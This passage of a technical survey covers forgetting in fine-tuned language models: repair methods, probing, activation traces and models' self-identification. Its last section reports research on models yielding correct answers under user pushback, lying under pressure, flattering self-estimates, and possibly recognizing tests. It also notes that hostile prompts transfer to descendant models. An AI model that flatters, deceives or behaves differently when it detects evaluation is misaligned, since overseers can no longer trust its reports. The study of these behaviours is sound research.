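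Merging also slightly raised the German medical models' general scores, but uniform averaging left the robot model unable to control its arm. Developers need to test an averaged model on both old and new tasks before relying on it.

### Undoing only some of the changes

Interpolation shrinks every change by the same proportion, including those the new skill depends on. Newer methods try to keep the useful changes and undo the harmful ones. They work on the matrix of changes, Δ (tuned weights minus original weights).

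Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, give each change a score:

S = |Δ| − m|Δ|/|W|

Here W is the original weight and m is the average size of the original weights in that matrix. The method keeps the changes with the highest scores and resets the other weights to their original values. The first term favours large changes, which probably matter for the new task. The second penalizes changes that are large compared with the original weight, which the researchers think cause more forgetting. Suppose m is 0.02 and two weights each change by 0.001. A weight that was originally 0.04 scores 0.0005, while one that was originally 0.01 scores −0.001, so the method is more likely to reset the second weight.

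Huang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3 8B to answer questions using Wikipedia. Its MMLU score fell from 65.9% to 24.2%, about the same as guessing. Pruning raised it to 65.6% and lowered the score on the trained task only from 96.6% to 96.4%. Interpolation left MMLU at 24.6%, although a different value of α might have done better. When they trained the model with low-rank adapters, MMLU stayed at 64.3% and the score on the trained task was 95.5%, which means much of the damage that pruning repaired was avoidable.

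Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, choose which changes to keep by their direction. They argue that training on small batches of examples leaves random changes in the weights that don't help with the task, and that nothing in training removes them. Their method splits Δ into directions with singular value decomposition, as Aissi and colleagues did for robot models. The sizes of the directions in a purely random matrix follow a known pattern, which yields a cutoff. For a square matrix, the method keeps a direction of size σₖ only if

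σₖ > 2.858 × median(σ)

In one matrix of a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, 30 of the 3,072 directions passed. The method keeps only the passing directions of Δ and adds them to the original weights. It needs no data or training and takes at most three minutes for a model of this size.

Abro and Tahir tested it on two small models, fine-tuning each separately on seven tasks and running nine general benchmarks on each of the 14 resulting models. Fine-tuning lowered 30 of the 126 scores by at least 3 points and raised 55 by at least 3. The table shows how much of the losses each method recovered, how much of the incidental gains it kept, and its accuracy on the trained task as a share of the fine-tuned model's.

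| Method | Losses recovered (%) | Gains kept (%) | Trained task kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral repair | 80.9 | 73.1 | 97.3 |
| Interpolation | 76.3 | 55.8 | 97.5 |
| Forgetting-aware pruning | 86.9 | −6.2 | 77.8 |

Forgetting-aware pruning recovered the most but harmed the trained task far more than its inventors had found; they reported that it kept 99.67% of trained-task accuracy. Each paper reports that its own method is best overall, so independent tests would be more convincing. Interpolation also compared better with spectral repair than the table suggests. It gave a better balance for four of the seven Llama models and tied for two, while spectral repair gave a better balance for six of the seven Qwen models.

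Few of the losses were in knowledge. Only 5 of the 42 scores on MMLU and two other tests of factual knowledge fell by 3 points or more, compared with 25 of the 84 scores on reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. On average, all three repair methods restored those five scores to at least their original level. The worst loss was in grade-school mathematics, where Qwen3.5-4B's score fell from 93.0% to 1.1% after training on medical questions. Spectral repair recovered 88% of that loss and interpolation 92%.

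The harmful part of Δ evidently differs from one kind of training to another, so a rule that works for medical questions may fail elsewhere. The success of spectral repair might suggest that small changes cause forgetting and large ones carry the new skill. In the robot models, however, merging restored language by removing the largest changes. Removing the single largest direction also brought back many hidden facts in Palit and colleagues' experiments.

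### Correcting the output

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the tuned weights alone. They attach a small side network, about 0.13% the size of the model, which reads the model's activations and adds a correction to its final hidden state h, just before the model turns that state into word probabilities:

h_repaired = h_tuned + λ(x)h_side

The number λ(x) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the prompt x. Training pushes it towards 1 for general questions and towards 0 for questions in the specialty, so that the correction doesn't disturb the new skill.

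A second network, trained on nine other fine-tuned versions of the same original model, generates the side network's weights. For a new specialist, it needs only a summary of how the specialist's activations differ from the original model's on 150 general prompts. The method therefore needs the original model for this comparison but never copies its weights into the specialist.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters to sort contract clauses, recognize requests to a voice assistant and answer questions about passages. The averages below cover 15 general benchmarks and all three specialties.

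| Model | Original | Tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.3 | 54.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 |

The repaired models kept 99.5% of their accuracy in the specialties. But repair recovered little of the accuracy lost on MMLU, which isn't apparent from the general averages. The original Llama scored 64.0% on MMLU, the three tuned versions scored 23.5–33.2%, and the repaired versions scored 28.1–38.5%.

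Some of the recovery was probably new learning. The side networks trained on labelled questions from the same 15 benchmarks, though not on the test questions, and several repaired models beat the original. On one common-sense test, the original Llama scored 79.3% and the repaired passage-reading version scored 83.2%. A fairer comparison would give the original model a side network with the same training, much as Deeb and Roger retrained the original in their recovery test.

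### What a successful repair proves

Suppose, for simplicity, that the insurer's model can produce the club's name, the Boardwalk, only because a single weight is 7. Fine-tuning on claims changes that weight to 0, so the recorded change is −7. Subtracting the recorded change restores the 7, and the model can produce the name again, even though the tuned model no longer contained it.

The same could happen on a larger scale with interpolation, forgetting-aware pruning and spectral repair, because all three put original weights, or a share of them, back into the model. If the repaired model still sorts claims well, the damage was separable from the new skill, and the insurer could have had a model that sorted claims and kept its earlier knowledge. But this doesn't show that the tuned model still held that knowledge before the repair.

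The less a repair takes from the original weights, the harder it is to attribute the recovered facts to them. Subtracting one common shift from the scores of all the old facts, as Palit and colleagues did, can't supply hundreds of separate answers. Spectral repair takes far more from the original. In the Llama matrix above, it reversed the changes in 3,042 of 3,072 directions, so the original weights could easily have supplied the lost facts.

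Methods that use only the tuned weights give stronger evidence that knowledge survived fine-tuning, because they can't add anything from the original model. Jain and colleagues, for example, restored a small network's ability to count letters by deleting a few of its neurons. Recovery after brief retraining is also stronger evidence if the retraining doesn't teach the tested facts.

HyperRepair falls in between. When Tang and colleagues gave every specialist the same side network, without information about how that specialist differed from the original model, Qwen's general average was 2.2 points lower than with the full method. It was still about 5 points above the unrepaired models, so most of the gain didn't depend on that information. Some of the knowledge may have survived in the tuned weights, but without the fairer comparison it is unclear how much the side network added.

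For a cleaner test in the bird experiments, Onda and colleagues did a separate run in which they trained only the part of the model that processes images. Between an early checkpoint and the final one, accuracy at matching unfamiliar birds to their names fell by 9.9 points. They then ignored the names and assigned each photograph to the category whose other photographs had the most similar activations. Accuracy on this test fell only from 91.2% to 88.0%. The final model could still tell most of the birds apart but was worse at connecting them with their names. The test used labelled photographs but no weights from the original model.

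The distinction matters for Drexler's argument that a service may be safer if it lacks certain information. Anyone who has the original weights can question the original model directly, so a repair that depends on them reveals little about how dangerous the service is. If the insurer's claims model leaks without the original model, the danger depends on the knowledge still in the leaked weights.

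## Probing the layers of fine-tuned models

Researchers can use linear probes to test for knowledge encoded in a model without changing its weights. Retraining and repair do change the weights, so neither directly shows what the model contained beforehand.

### How a probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether the claims model still encodes where bands played their first gigs. They write several thousand sentences placing bands at clubs, half of them true and half false. They run the model on each sentence and save the activations h at the last token, separately for every layer. For each layer, they then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

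p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is high for true sentences and low for false ones. Only the probe learns, and the claims model stays as it was. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) follows this procedure to decode steps of reasoning, training on 80% of the examples and testing on the other 20%. For the gigs, the test sentences should be about bands that the probe has never seen, so that it can't have learned their first gigs itself.

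The probe's accuracy means little without comparisons. Guessing would score 50%, since half the sentences are true. A probe can beat that without any help from the model's knowledge of music, by memorizing which clubs hosted many first gigs and which hosted few. To see how much a probe can memorize, the researchers give each club a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Knowledge of music doesn't help with this task, so a high score would mean the probe had memorized the clubs. Finally, they train a new probe on the original model's activations for the same sentences, which is the only comparison that can show whether fine-tuning caused forgetting.

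Suppose the claims model names the right club for 30% of the bands, the probe classifies 75% of the test sentences correctly, and the control probe with random labels reaches 50%. The control does no better than guessing, so memorized clubs probably don't explain the 75%. But it would be wrong to conclude that the model encodes 75% of the facts and hides 45% of them. If the probe can decode a share s of the facts and guesses the rest, then

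s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.75

and s is 50%. The gap between encoded and shown knowledge is then about 20 percentage points. Even this may be too generous, because activations that reveal only a band's home city would rule out many clubs and raise the probe's score.

Showing that fine-tuning hid anything in this example requires the original model's scores. If the original model also named 30% of the clubs and its probe also scored 75%, fine-tuning probably changed little. If the original named 50% of the clubs and its probe scored 75%, the claims model still encodes the facts about as well as before but names fewer of them. If the original's probe scored 90%, which corresponds to 80% of the facts, then a linear probe can no longer recover 30% of the facts after fine-tuning, though a more complex probe might.

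Other probes predict whether a model's answer will be right, and they can succeed just by recognizing hard questions. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), such a probe beat predictions from features of the prompt, such as the type of question, by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. The paper points out that a model's activations must encode its decision whether to refuse, but need not encode whether its answer is correct. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that an item's identity alone was enough to predict errors on one task with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding activations to predictions based on the models' outputs raised scores by only 0.002 to 0.06 across two tasks and two models.

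### Early studies of grammar

Researchers began probing fine-tuned language models layer by layer when the leading models were encoders such as BERT, which process text but aren't designed to generate it. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned three encoders and tested whether probes could detect features of a sentence, such as whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Fine-tuning changed the probes' accuracy mostly in the upper layers, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others.

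Some of the apparent gains came from information moving between tokens. After the encoder RoBERTa was fine-tuned to judge grammar, the word-order probe's accuracy in the upper half of the model rose by 5.4 points when the probe used only the first token, but by 1.7 points when it used the average of all tokens. Fine-tuning had changed attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, so that the first token received information from more of the sentence. In principle, knowledge could also appear to be lost if attention stopped carrying information to the token that the probe uses.

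Mosbach and colleagues had no such explanation for the losses they observed. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on the sentiment of film reviews lowered the same probe's accuracy in the upper layers by 7.2 points with the first token and 4.9 with the average. They couldn't tell whether fine-tuning had removed the information or only rearranged it so that a linear probe no longer worked.

Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, used a measure meant to show how much of a probe's success comes from the activations and how much from the probe's own learning. It counts the bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who has the activations, including the cost of training the probe:

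compression = N log₂K / bits needed

Here N is the number of examples and K is the number of possible labels. A compression of 1 means the activations don't help predict the labels, and higher values mean the labels are easier to read from the activations.

One study fine-tuned three encoders on MNLI, a collection of 393,000 sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. The losses were concentrated in the final layers and largest in XLNet. Compression for grammatical relations fell from 7.3 to 3.1 in XLNet's last layer, compared with 14.1 to 13.5 in its middle layer and 11.1 to 9.8 in BERT's last layer. The last layers feed the output, so it makes sense that training on a new task changes them most.

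The amount of training also matters. *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models* (Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2022) reports that a probe on BERT's last layer could detect swapped words with 83.2% accuracy before fine-tuning. After BERT was trained to identify duplicate questions with five passes through 364,000 pairs, the probe's accuracy was 54.1%, close to guessing. With only 7,000 pairs, it was 77.5%. But when BERT was trained on the small set for as many updates as one pass through the full set, the two sets gave nearly identical results. The number of updates therefore seems to have caused the drop, rather than the variety of the examples.

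Mehrafarin and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning on a second task could reverse the changes. It did when the two datasets were of similar size, but 3,600 examples couldn't undo the effect of 364,000. The successful reversals are weak evidence that the information had survived, because one of the second tasks was judging grammar, which also raises the word-order probe's score in a BERT with no earlier fine-tuning.

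All three studies mainly probed knowledge of language in encoders with roughly a hundred million parameters or fewer. Fayyaz and colleagues included tasks such as labelling the names of events, but a model can do much of this from the sentence itself. None of the studies tested for stored facts about the world, such as where Oasis first played.

### Behaviour changes before activations do

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* why the number of updates might matter so much. They trained small generative transformers on an artificial language in which every symbol could be written in several equivalent ways, much as "Approve" and "Claim approved" mean the same thing. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only half of these forms.

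The models soon produced almost none of the dropped forms. But when a dropped form appeared in their input, their activations were still nearly the same as for an equivalent form that remained in use, and they predicted the continuation just as well. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training, so testing only the models' output would have dated the forgetting far too early.

The learning rate affected the two changes differently. If every update pushes a weight in the same direction, t updates of size η move it by about ηt. If the updates are random, they partly cancel and move it by only about η√t. The number of updates needed to move a distance D is therefore

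steady push: t = D/η

random drift: t = (D/η)²

Halving the learning rate should double the number of training steps needed for a change that the new task drives, and quadruple the number needed for one caused by accumulated noise. At three learning rates, the change in what the models wrote followed the first rule and the change in their activations followed the second. Luo and colleagues conclude that the later loss in the activations comes from accumulated noise and not from anything the new task requires. Pulling the weights gently towards their original values delayed or prevented this loss without affecting what the models learned to write.

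They found the same order of events in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before the 100th update, and its activations for French text deteriorated only after that. It recovered French immediately if French returned to the training data before the deterioration began, but relearned it much less readily afterwards. They also found a similar delay, in limited cases, when they changed only the formatting habits of two small Qwen models that write code.

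If facts behave like this, an insurer that keeps training its claims model long after the model has learned the job could erase knowledge that was previously only hidden. But the experiments tested rules and languages, which a model uses constantly. A fact that appeared a few times in pretraining may be easier to lose.

### Facts in generative models

Little published work probes factual knowledge in each layer of a generative model both before and after specialization. Most recent studies of factual knowledge either don't probe the original model or test deliberate erasure.

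*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) probed OLMo 2-Instruct, a model tuned for conversation. Its training text is public, so the researchers could check which facts that text contained. For rare facts, a linear probe reportedly separated the activations with a score of 84%, while the model answered 54% of the questions correctly. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because guessing usually gives about 50% on this kind of score and less on a multiple-choice question.

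Their study tested the probe on events that happened after the model's release, a useful control that most others lack. Across three model sizes, with no worked examples in the prompt, the probe scored 71–83% on material from the training data but only 51–64% on the later events, so it seems to depend on facts the model has read. The control is imperfect because the researchers kept only those later events that the models always got wrong when answering freely. Without a probe of the base model, we also can't tell from the results whether tuning for conversation created the gap between the knowledge a model encodes and the knowledge it shows in its answers, or whether the gap already existed.

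Other studies have also reported that activations can be more informative than answers. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on a few dozen examples often estimated economic statistics from activations more accurately than the language model did in its written answers, especially for less common statistics. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) initially reported that activations identified correct answers up to 32 points more accurately than the model's own probabilities on factual benchmarks. However, they trained their method on 50 questions with known answers and used none to adjust the model's probabilities. They have since retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the early figures are a poor basis for estimating how much information is in the activations but missing from the answers.

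Studies of unlearning compare facts before and after a change to the model. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) applies Llama 3.1's own output step to its middle layers to measure the probability they already give the correct answer. For English facts, this was 29.4% before erasure. Changing layer 9 cut it to 1.5% and changing layer 16 cut it to 2.4%, but changing layer 30 left it at 29.4%. Changes to a late layer can't affect the layers before it, so a model can stop giving an answer that its middle layers still contain. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains a small decoder at each layer to write out the supposedly erased answers. This is a stronger tool, but controls matter even more because the decoder can learn the answers itself.

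Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to ordinary fine-tuning in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it couldn't. Its accuracy on other questions it could answer before fine-tuning reached 93% while it was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

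Much of the forgetting depended on how similar the new facts were to old ones. It grew sharply with the number of new facts when they were about invented places with realistic names, but was close to zero even after a million facts when the names were random strings. Penalizing changes in the model's output probabilities cut forgetting to about 2 points and kept the activations for other known entities from drifting.

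Activations can drift without losing information. If fine-tuning rotates all the activations in the same way, a probe trained on the original model will fail, but a new probe trained on the tuned model will work as well as before. So we can't tell from the drift that Kaplan and colleagues measured how many facts were still decodable.

The clearest evidence about which facts a fine-tuned model keeps comes from its outputs. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions. Its exact-match score on trivia fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its score on the non-medical part of MMLU rose slightly, from 64.8% to 65.5%. When they tested the same facts as both free-answer and multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8% on free answers but hardly changed on multiple choice. The model also ranked the first token of the correct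 answer highest almost as often as before.

Chen and colleagues read 300 of the medical model's wrong answers to questions that the original model got right. In 77% of them, the problem was format or length. When four worked examples were added to the prompt, the medical model answered 90% of the 300 questions correctly. It must still have stored most of those facts, although the experiment doesn't show in which layers.

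### Information that a model doesn't use

Suppose a layer's activations include two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and h₂ is high whenever a sentence about a band is true. If the next layer computes

3h₁ + 0h₂

then h₂ has no effect on what follows, but a probe with weights of 0 and 1 can read it perfectly. Fine-tuning on claims could produce this situation just by shrinking the weight on h₂. The fact would remain encoded and the model would stop acting on it, much as OpenVLA encoded some information about the correct picture that never reached the robot's arm.

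A probe's accuracy alone can't show whether a model uses the information the probe detects. Researchers have to change that information, for example by raising or lowering h₂ while the model is running, and see whether the model's answer changes. The same is true of probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use.

### Traces of the training subject

Activations can also reveal what fine-tuning added. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Julian Minder and colleagues compared the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models to those of the original models. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had trained on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. Another six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one favoured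 cats after training on lists of numbers.

The researchers ran each pair of models on 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in the middle layer:

δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original)

They then translated δ into words by inserting it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a token. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary". Depending on the kind of model, 20–80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training. They also added a multiple of δ to the tuned model's activations while it answered everyday requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the baking model wrote a heading about cake baking.

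To measure how informative this was, they had GPT-5 try to work out what each model had learned. A second model graded GPT-5's description from 1 to 5, where a score of 2 or more meant that GPT-5 had identified the broad subject.

| What GPT-5 had | Grade 2 or more (% of models) | Grade 4 or more (% of models) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results and 5 test prompts | 91 | 30 |
| Activation results alone | 82 | 24 |
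| Ordinary answers and 50 test prompts | 39 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. When every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss through a constant bias towards baking. To test this, they replaced the part of the tuned model's activations that lay along δ with the original model's. Predictions of the training documents got worse in all three models tested, and predictions of ordinary web text improved in two of them. The models were therefore using this information, which somewhat reduced their general ability. The bias towards baking resembles the shared shift that hid old facts in Palit and colleagues' experiments, but Minder and colleagues didn't test whether removing it brought back any facts.

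They caution that such narrow training makes the traces artificially strong. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten training documents weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts of each, GPT-5's average grade never rose above 2. But in one model, the added text also made the false facts harder to teach. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, and adapting models to a broader field left weaker traces than narrow training did.

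A model fine-tuned only on insurance claims would probably show a clear trace of insurance, even when processing a recipe. Anyone with the weights from before and after fine-tuning could then guess what it was trained for, but even from a strong trace they couldn't tell whether the model had lost its knowledge of the Boardwalk.

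## What specialized models say about their identity and developers

Anyone can ask a model who made it without access to its weights, but the answer is often wrong. A specialized model may name a company that had no part in its fine-tuning. A wrong answer isn't necessarily a sign of forgetting, because it can come from the model the developer started with, text written by other models, deliberate training or instructions given at run time.

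### Where an answer can come from

Suppose the insurer built its claims model from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and the claims model tells customers that Alibaba made it. The answer probably comes from the parent model, which Alibaba trained to give it, and nothing in the claims data trained the claims model to answer differently. The insurer can check by asking the parent model the same question. An outsider who doesn't know which model is the parent has to identify it first.

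If the claims model says OpenAI made it, the most likely source is text that other models wrote. Training data often include ChatGPT's replies, some of which mention that OpenAI made it. A model that learns to predict those replies may repeat the claim about itself. The insurer can delete such statements from its own data and fine-tune the parent model again. If the new model still says OpenAI made it, the statements were probably in the parent's training data, which the insurer usually can't inspect.

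The insurer could also train the model to give the insurer's name. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) describes a side effect of such training in Tülu 3, a general model that the research institute Ai2 built from Meta's Llama 3.1. A small set of prompts taught Tülu 3 that Ai2 had made it, and it then sometimes said that Ai2 had made other companies' models too. Because Ai2 released all of Tülu's training data, researchers can test the effect of those prompts by removing them and repeating the training. With a closed model, an outsider can reword or translate the question of who made it to see whether the model has only memorized a reply.

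Many services place hidden instructions before the user's message, and these may include a name for the model. The insurer can test their effect by running the same weights without the instructions and then with a false name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) questioned four reasoning models through their programming interfaces, which usually leave out the instructions used in a company's chat product. The models named the right family in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact model name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason before answering, gave much less certain answers about their identities, so the researchers used them for experiments that manipulated which model they identified as.

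An answer may also describe a different part of the system from the one being asked about. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) collected self-descriptions from anonymous models on LMArena, a public site for comparing models. Several of the site's own routers, which pass each question to another model, called themselves ChatGPT. That name may have been correct for the model that wrote the reply. Two Nvidia models on the site called themselves Llama Nemotron, a product name that includes Llama, the name of Meta's model family.

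### Identifying the parent without asking

Developers can name the parent model on a model card, the description they publish with a model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that this is optional and that model-sharing sites cannot verify it. Some cards and announcements are wrong. According to *Origin Tracer* (2025), the developer of Reflection-70B said it came from Llama 3.1 70B, but it came from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B.

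Someone with access to a model's weights can compare them directly with those of a possible parent model. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) examines how the attention weights vary from layer to layer. An Nvidia model built from Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same pattern as the original, despite extensive instruction tuning. Two reasoning models built from Qwen2.5 7B also kept their parent's pattern. In a comparison of twelve models from various families, most correlations between the models' patterns were only 0.3 to 0.7.

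For smaller models, outputs can be enough to identify which model another was derived from. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) check whether two models' outputs are more alike than those of unrelated models. They tested this method on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. It found 80–90% of the true parent-descendant pairs, and 90–95% of the pairs it identified were correct.

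Another method of identifying the parent uses its fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to its training text, and models later built from it should inherit some of that increase. If the claims model assigns unusually high probability to one company's fine-tuning data, it may descend from that company's model. The parent's identity also matters for security. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* cites evidence that hostile prompts designed for one model work better on its descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models.

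### Answers that name the parent's developer

Zheng, Wu and colleagues found in *Just Ask* (January 2026) that 11 of 41 models named a developer other than their own. Some of the 11 look less mistaken once we know which models they were derived from.

One of the 11, ByteDance's UI-TARS, which operates computers by looking at the screen, named Alibaba Cloud. ByteDance's *UI TARS 1.5 7B* says only that the model is "built upon a powerful vision-language model". The model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, ByteDance's *UI-TARS-1.5-7B*, carries the architecture label of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. Together, the label and the model's answer make it likely that Alibaba's model is the parent, though ByteDance could have trained new weights in the same architecture. Comparing the two models' weights could settle the question.

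A model from the German company TNG named DeepSeek as its developer. TNG makes its "Chimera" models by combining the weights of existing ones. According to TNG Technology Consulting's *DeepSeek R1T Chimera* (2025), the first version combined DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. The second version combined three DeepSeek models, according to the company's *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025). The Chimera tested in the survey was listed in November 2025 and probably had a similar origin. Combining weights doesn't add any text that names TNG, so the model had no obvious way to learn that TNG had made it.

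If Alibaba did most of the training behind UI-TARS, "Alibaba" is a reasonable answer to a question about who made it, and calling such answers errors would be misleading. The model still shows this knowledge from its parent model after ByteDance trained it to operate a computer.

### How often models give the wrong identity

In an early measurement, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, November 2024) asked 27 models up to 77 questions each about their identity and origins, stopping as soon as a model gave a confused answer. Seven of the models (26%) gave one. The most common mistake was naming the wrong creator, which accounted for 63% of the confused answers.

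None of the four models classed as fine-tuned gave a confused answer. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes confusion less likely, but four models are too few to show this. About 30% of the other 23 models gave confused answers, and at that rate, none of four models would give one about a quarter of the time. All four fine-tuned models were also versions of Llama 2.

The researchers then checked whether the confused models were copies of the models they named. They gave the models the same questions, counted the parts of speech in the answers and calculated the distance between each pair of models:

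d = √Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the frequencies of one part of speech, such as nouns, in the two models' answers. Two sizes of GPT-2 differed by only 0.9, while the confused models differed much more from the models they named. Li and colleagues concluded that the confused models were distinct from those models and that the false identities were hallucinations.

Comparing models' writing styles can't rule out a shared origin, because fine-tuning can change a model's style while leaving most of its weights nearly the same. The comparison can also make unrelated models look similar. DeepSeek's model and Yi-34B, which come from different companies, had similar styles on one set of questions and different styles on another. Even if the models that misidentified themselves weren't copies, they could have learned the false names from text that other models wrote.

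The Chinese company iFlytek gave that explanation when its Spark model appeared to name OpenAI as its developer. By the time of the study, Spark answered every identity question with the same few sentences naming iFlytek. The company had evidently corrected the answer through training or instructions, but this doesn't show that Spark had learned anything else about itself.

*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, August 2026) reports a newer test, which held 90 or 120 conversations with each of 16 general models, using questions designed to expose inconsistent answers. Models directly claimed a false identity in 0% to 82% of their conversations. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rate, while GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B were at or near zero. When models named another developer, it was usually Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

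These rates don't show that confusion has become more common since 2024, because the earlier study counted models and this one counts conversations with deliberately difficult questions. A language model graded the answers, with no human labels for comparison, and in a spot check it was inconsistent in separating direct claims from hedged ones.

The rate fell sharply between successive versions of some models, from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus and from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6. Krishna and Jain suggest that developers trained the newer versions more thoroughly on their identities, though they didn't test this.

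Cursor built Composer 2, a specialized coding assistant, from Kimi K2.5. If Composer 2 inherited Kimi's confusion, it might name Anthropic or OpenAI under similar questioning and never mention Moonshot, the company that made Kimi. When a coding assistant names another company, that company may have made its parent model, or the assistant may be repeating its parent's mistake. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask the suspected parent the same questions and check the lineage by another method.

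### Descriptions that would fit any assistant

A model can give its correct name and still know little about how it behaves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (September 2026) tested whether models could predict their own behaviour. They measured nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure and misusing tools. In one evaluation, they recorded for each MMLU subject how often each model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. They then asked the model to predict those rates.

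The researchers scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. As a control, they asked the same questions about capable AI agents in general.

| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Its answers about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answers about AI in general, given a description | 0.16 |
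| Its answers about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answers about AI in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models predicted their behaviour better when they saw the test questions, but asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI in general. Each model's answers correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the answers mostly reflect a general theory of AI assistants, probably learned from text about them. Asking about the model itself mainly made the answers more flattering. On a scale from 0 to 1, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower than those of AI agents in general.

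The answers weren't entirely generic. Predictions based on the exact questions added a little information beyond other models' measured behaviour (the correlation was 0.12 after accounting for that behaviour). Some of the frontier models behaved almost identically across conditions, which left little variation to predict. They may have recognized the tests.

In a separate experiment, the researchers used low-rank adapters to try to train self-knowledge into four models. They measured each model's bias towards answering yes, meaning how much more often it endorsed a behaviour when "yes" was the endorsing answer than when "no" was. In each training example, the model saw several questions and had to say how many out of 100 like them it would answer with yes. The correct answer came from its own measured behaviour.

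On 40 question categories left out of training, the correlation between the models' predictions and their actual bias ranged from −0.17 to 0.76 before training and from 0.72 to 0.95 after it. But the training also changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict. Qwen2.5 72B's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with its new behaviour and 0.95 with its old behaviour, so they partly described how it behaved before training. The paper reports the same pattern for Llama 3.3 70B, whose behaviour changed most, but the paper's table shows the reverse, with correlations of 0.93 for the new behaviour and 0.74 for the old.

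The models also gained only narrow knowledge of themselves. In another run, the researchers trained Llama on 30,000 examples to predict features of its next reply, such as the second word. Its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its general self-descriptions and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

None of these models was a specialist, but the results suggest that the model a specialist is fine-tuned from may have little self-knowledge to lose. They also suggest that a model's self-description can become outdated. If an insurer trains its claims model to reject more borderline claims, the model may still describe itself as the helpful general assistant it was before.

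### Knowing about AI companies

A model can be wrong about who developed it and still know about AI companies. If it falsely says OpenAI made it, it must have learned that OpenAI makes such models. A correct answer may be a memorized reply from a model that knows nothing else about the industry.

General models can often identify a model family by name but not by its writing. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to identify one another from their names. Most recognized the Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT families but did poorly on GLM, a Chinese family. When asked which of the ten had written a passage, the same models were right only 10–11% of the time, about the same as guessing. For the longer passages, they chose GPT or Claude models almost 98% of the time, although those models had written 40% of the texts.

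In one case GPT-5 ruled out its own name on the grounds that GPT-5 hadn't been released. The mistake is understandable, since most of a model's pretraining text was written before anyone had heard of the model. A model can therefore have extensive knowledge of the AI industry despite being trained on almost no text about itself.

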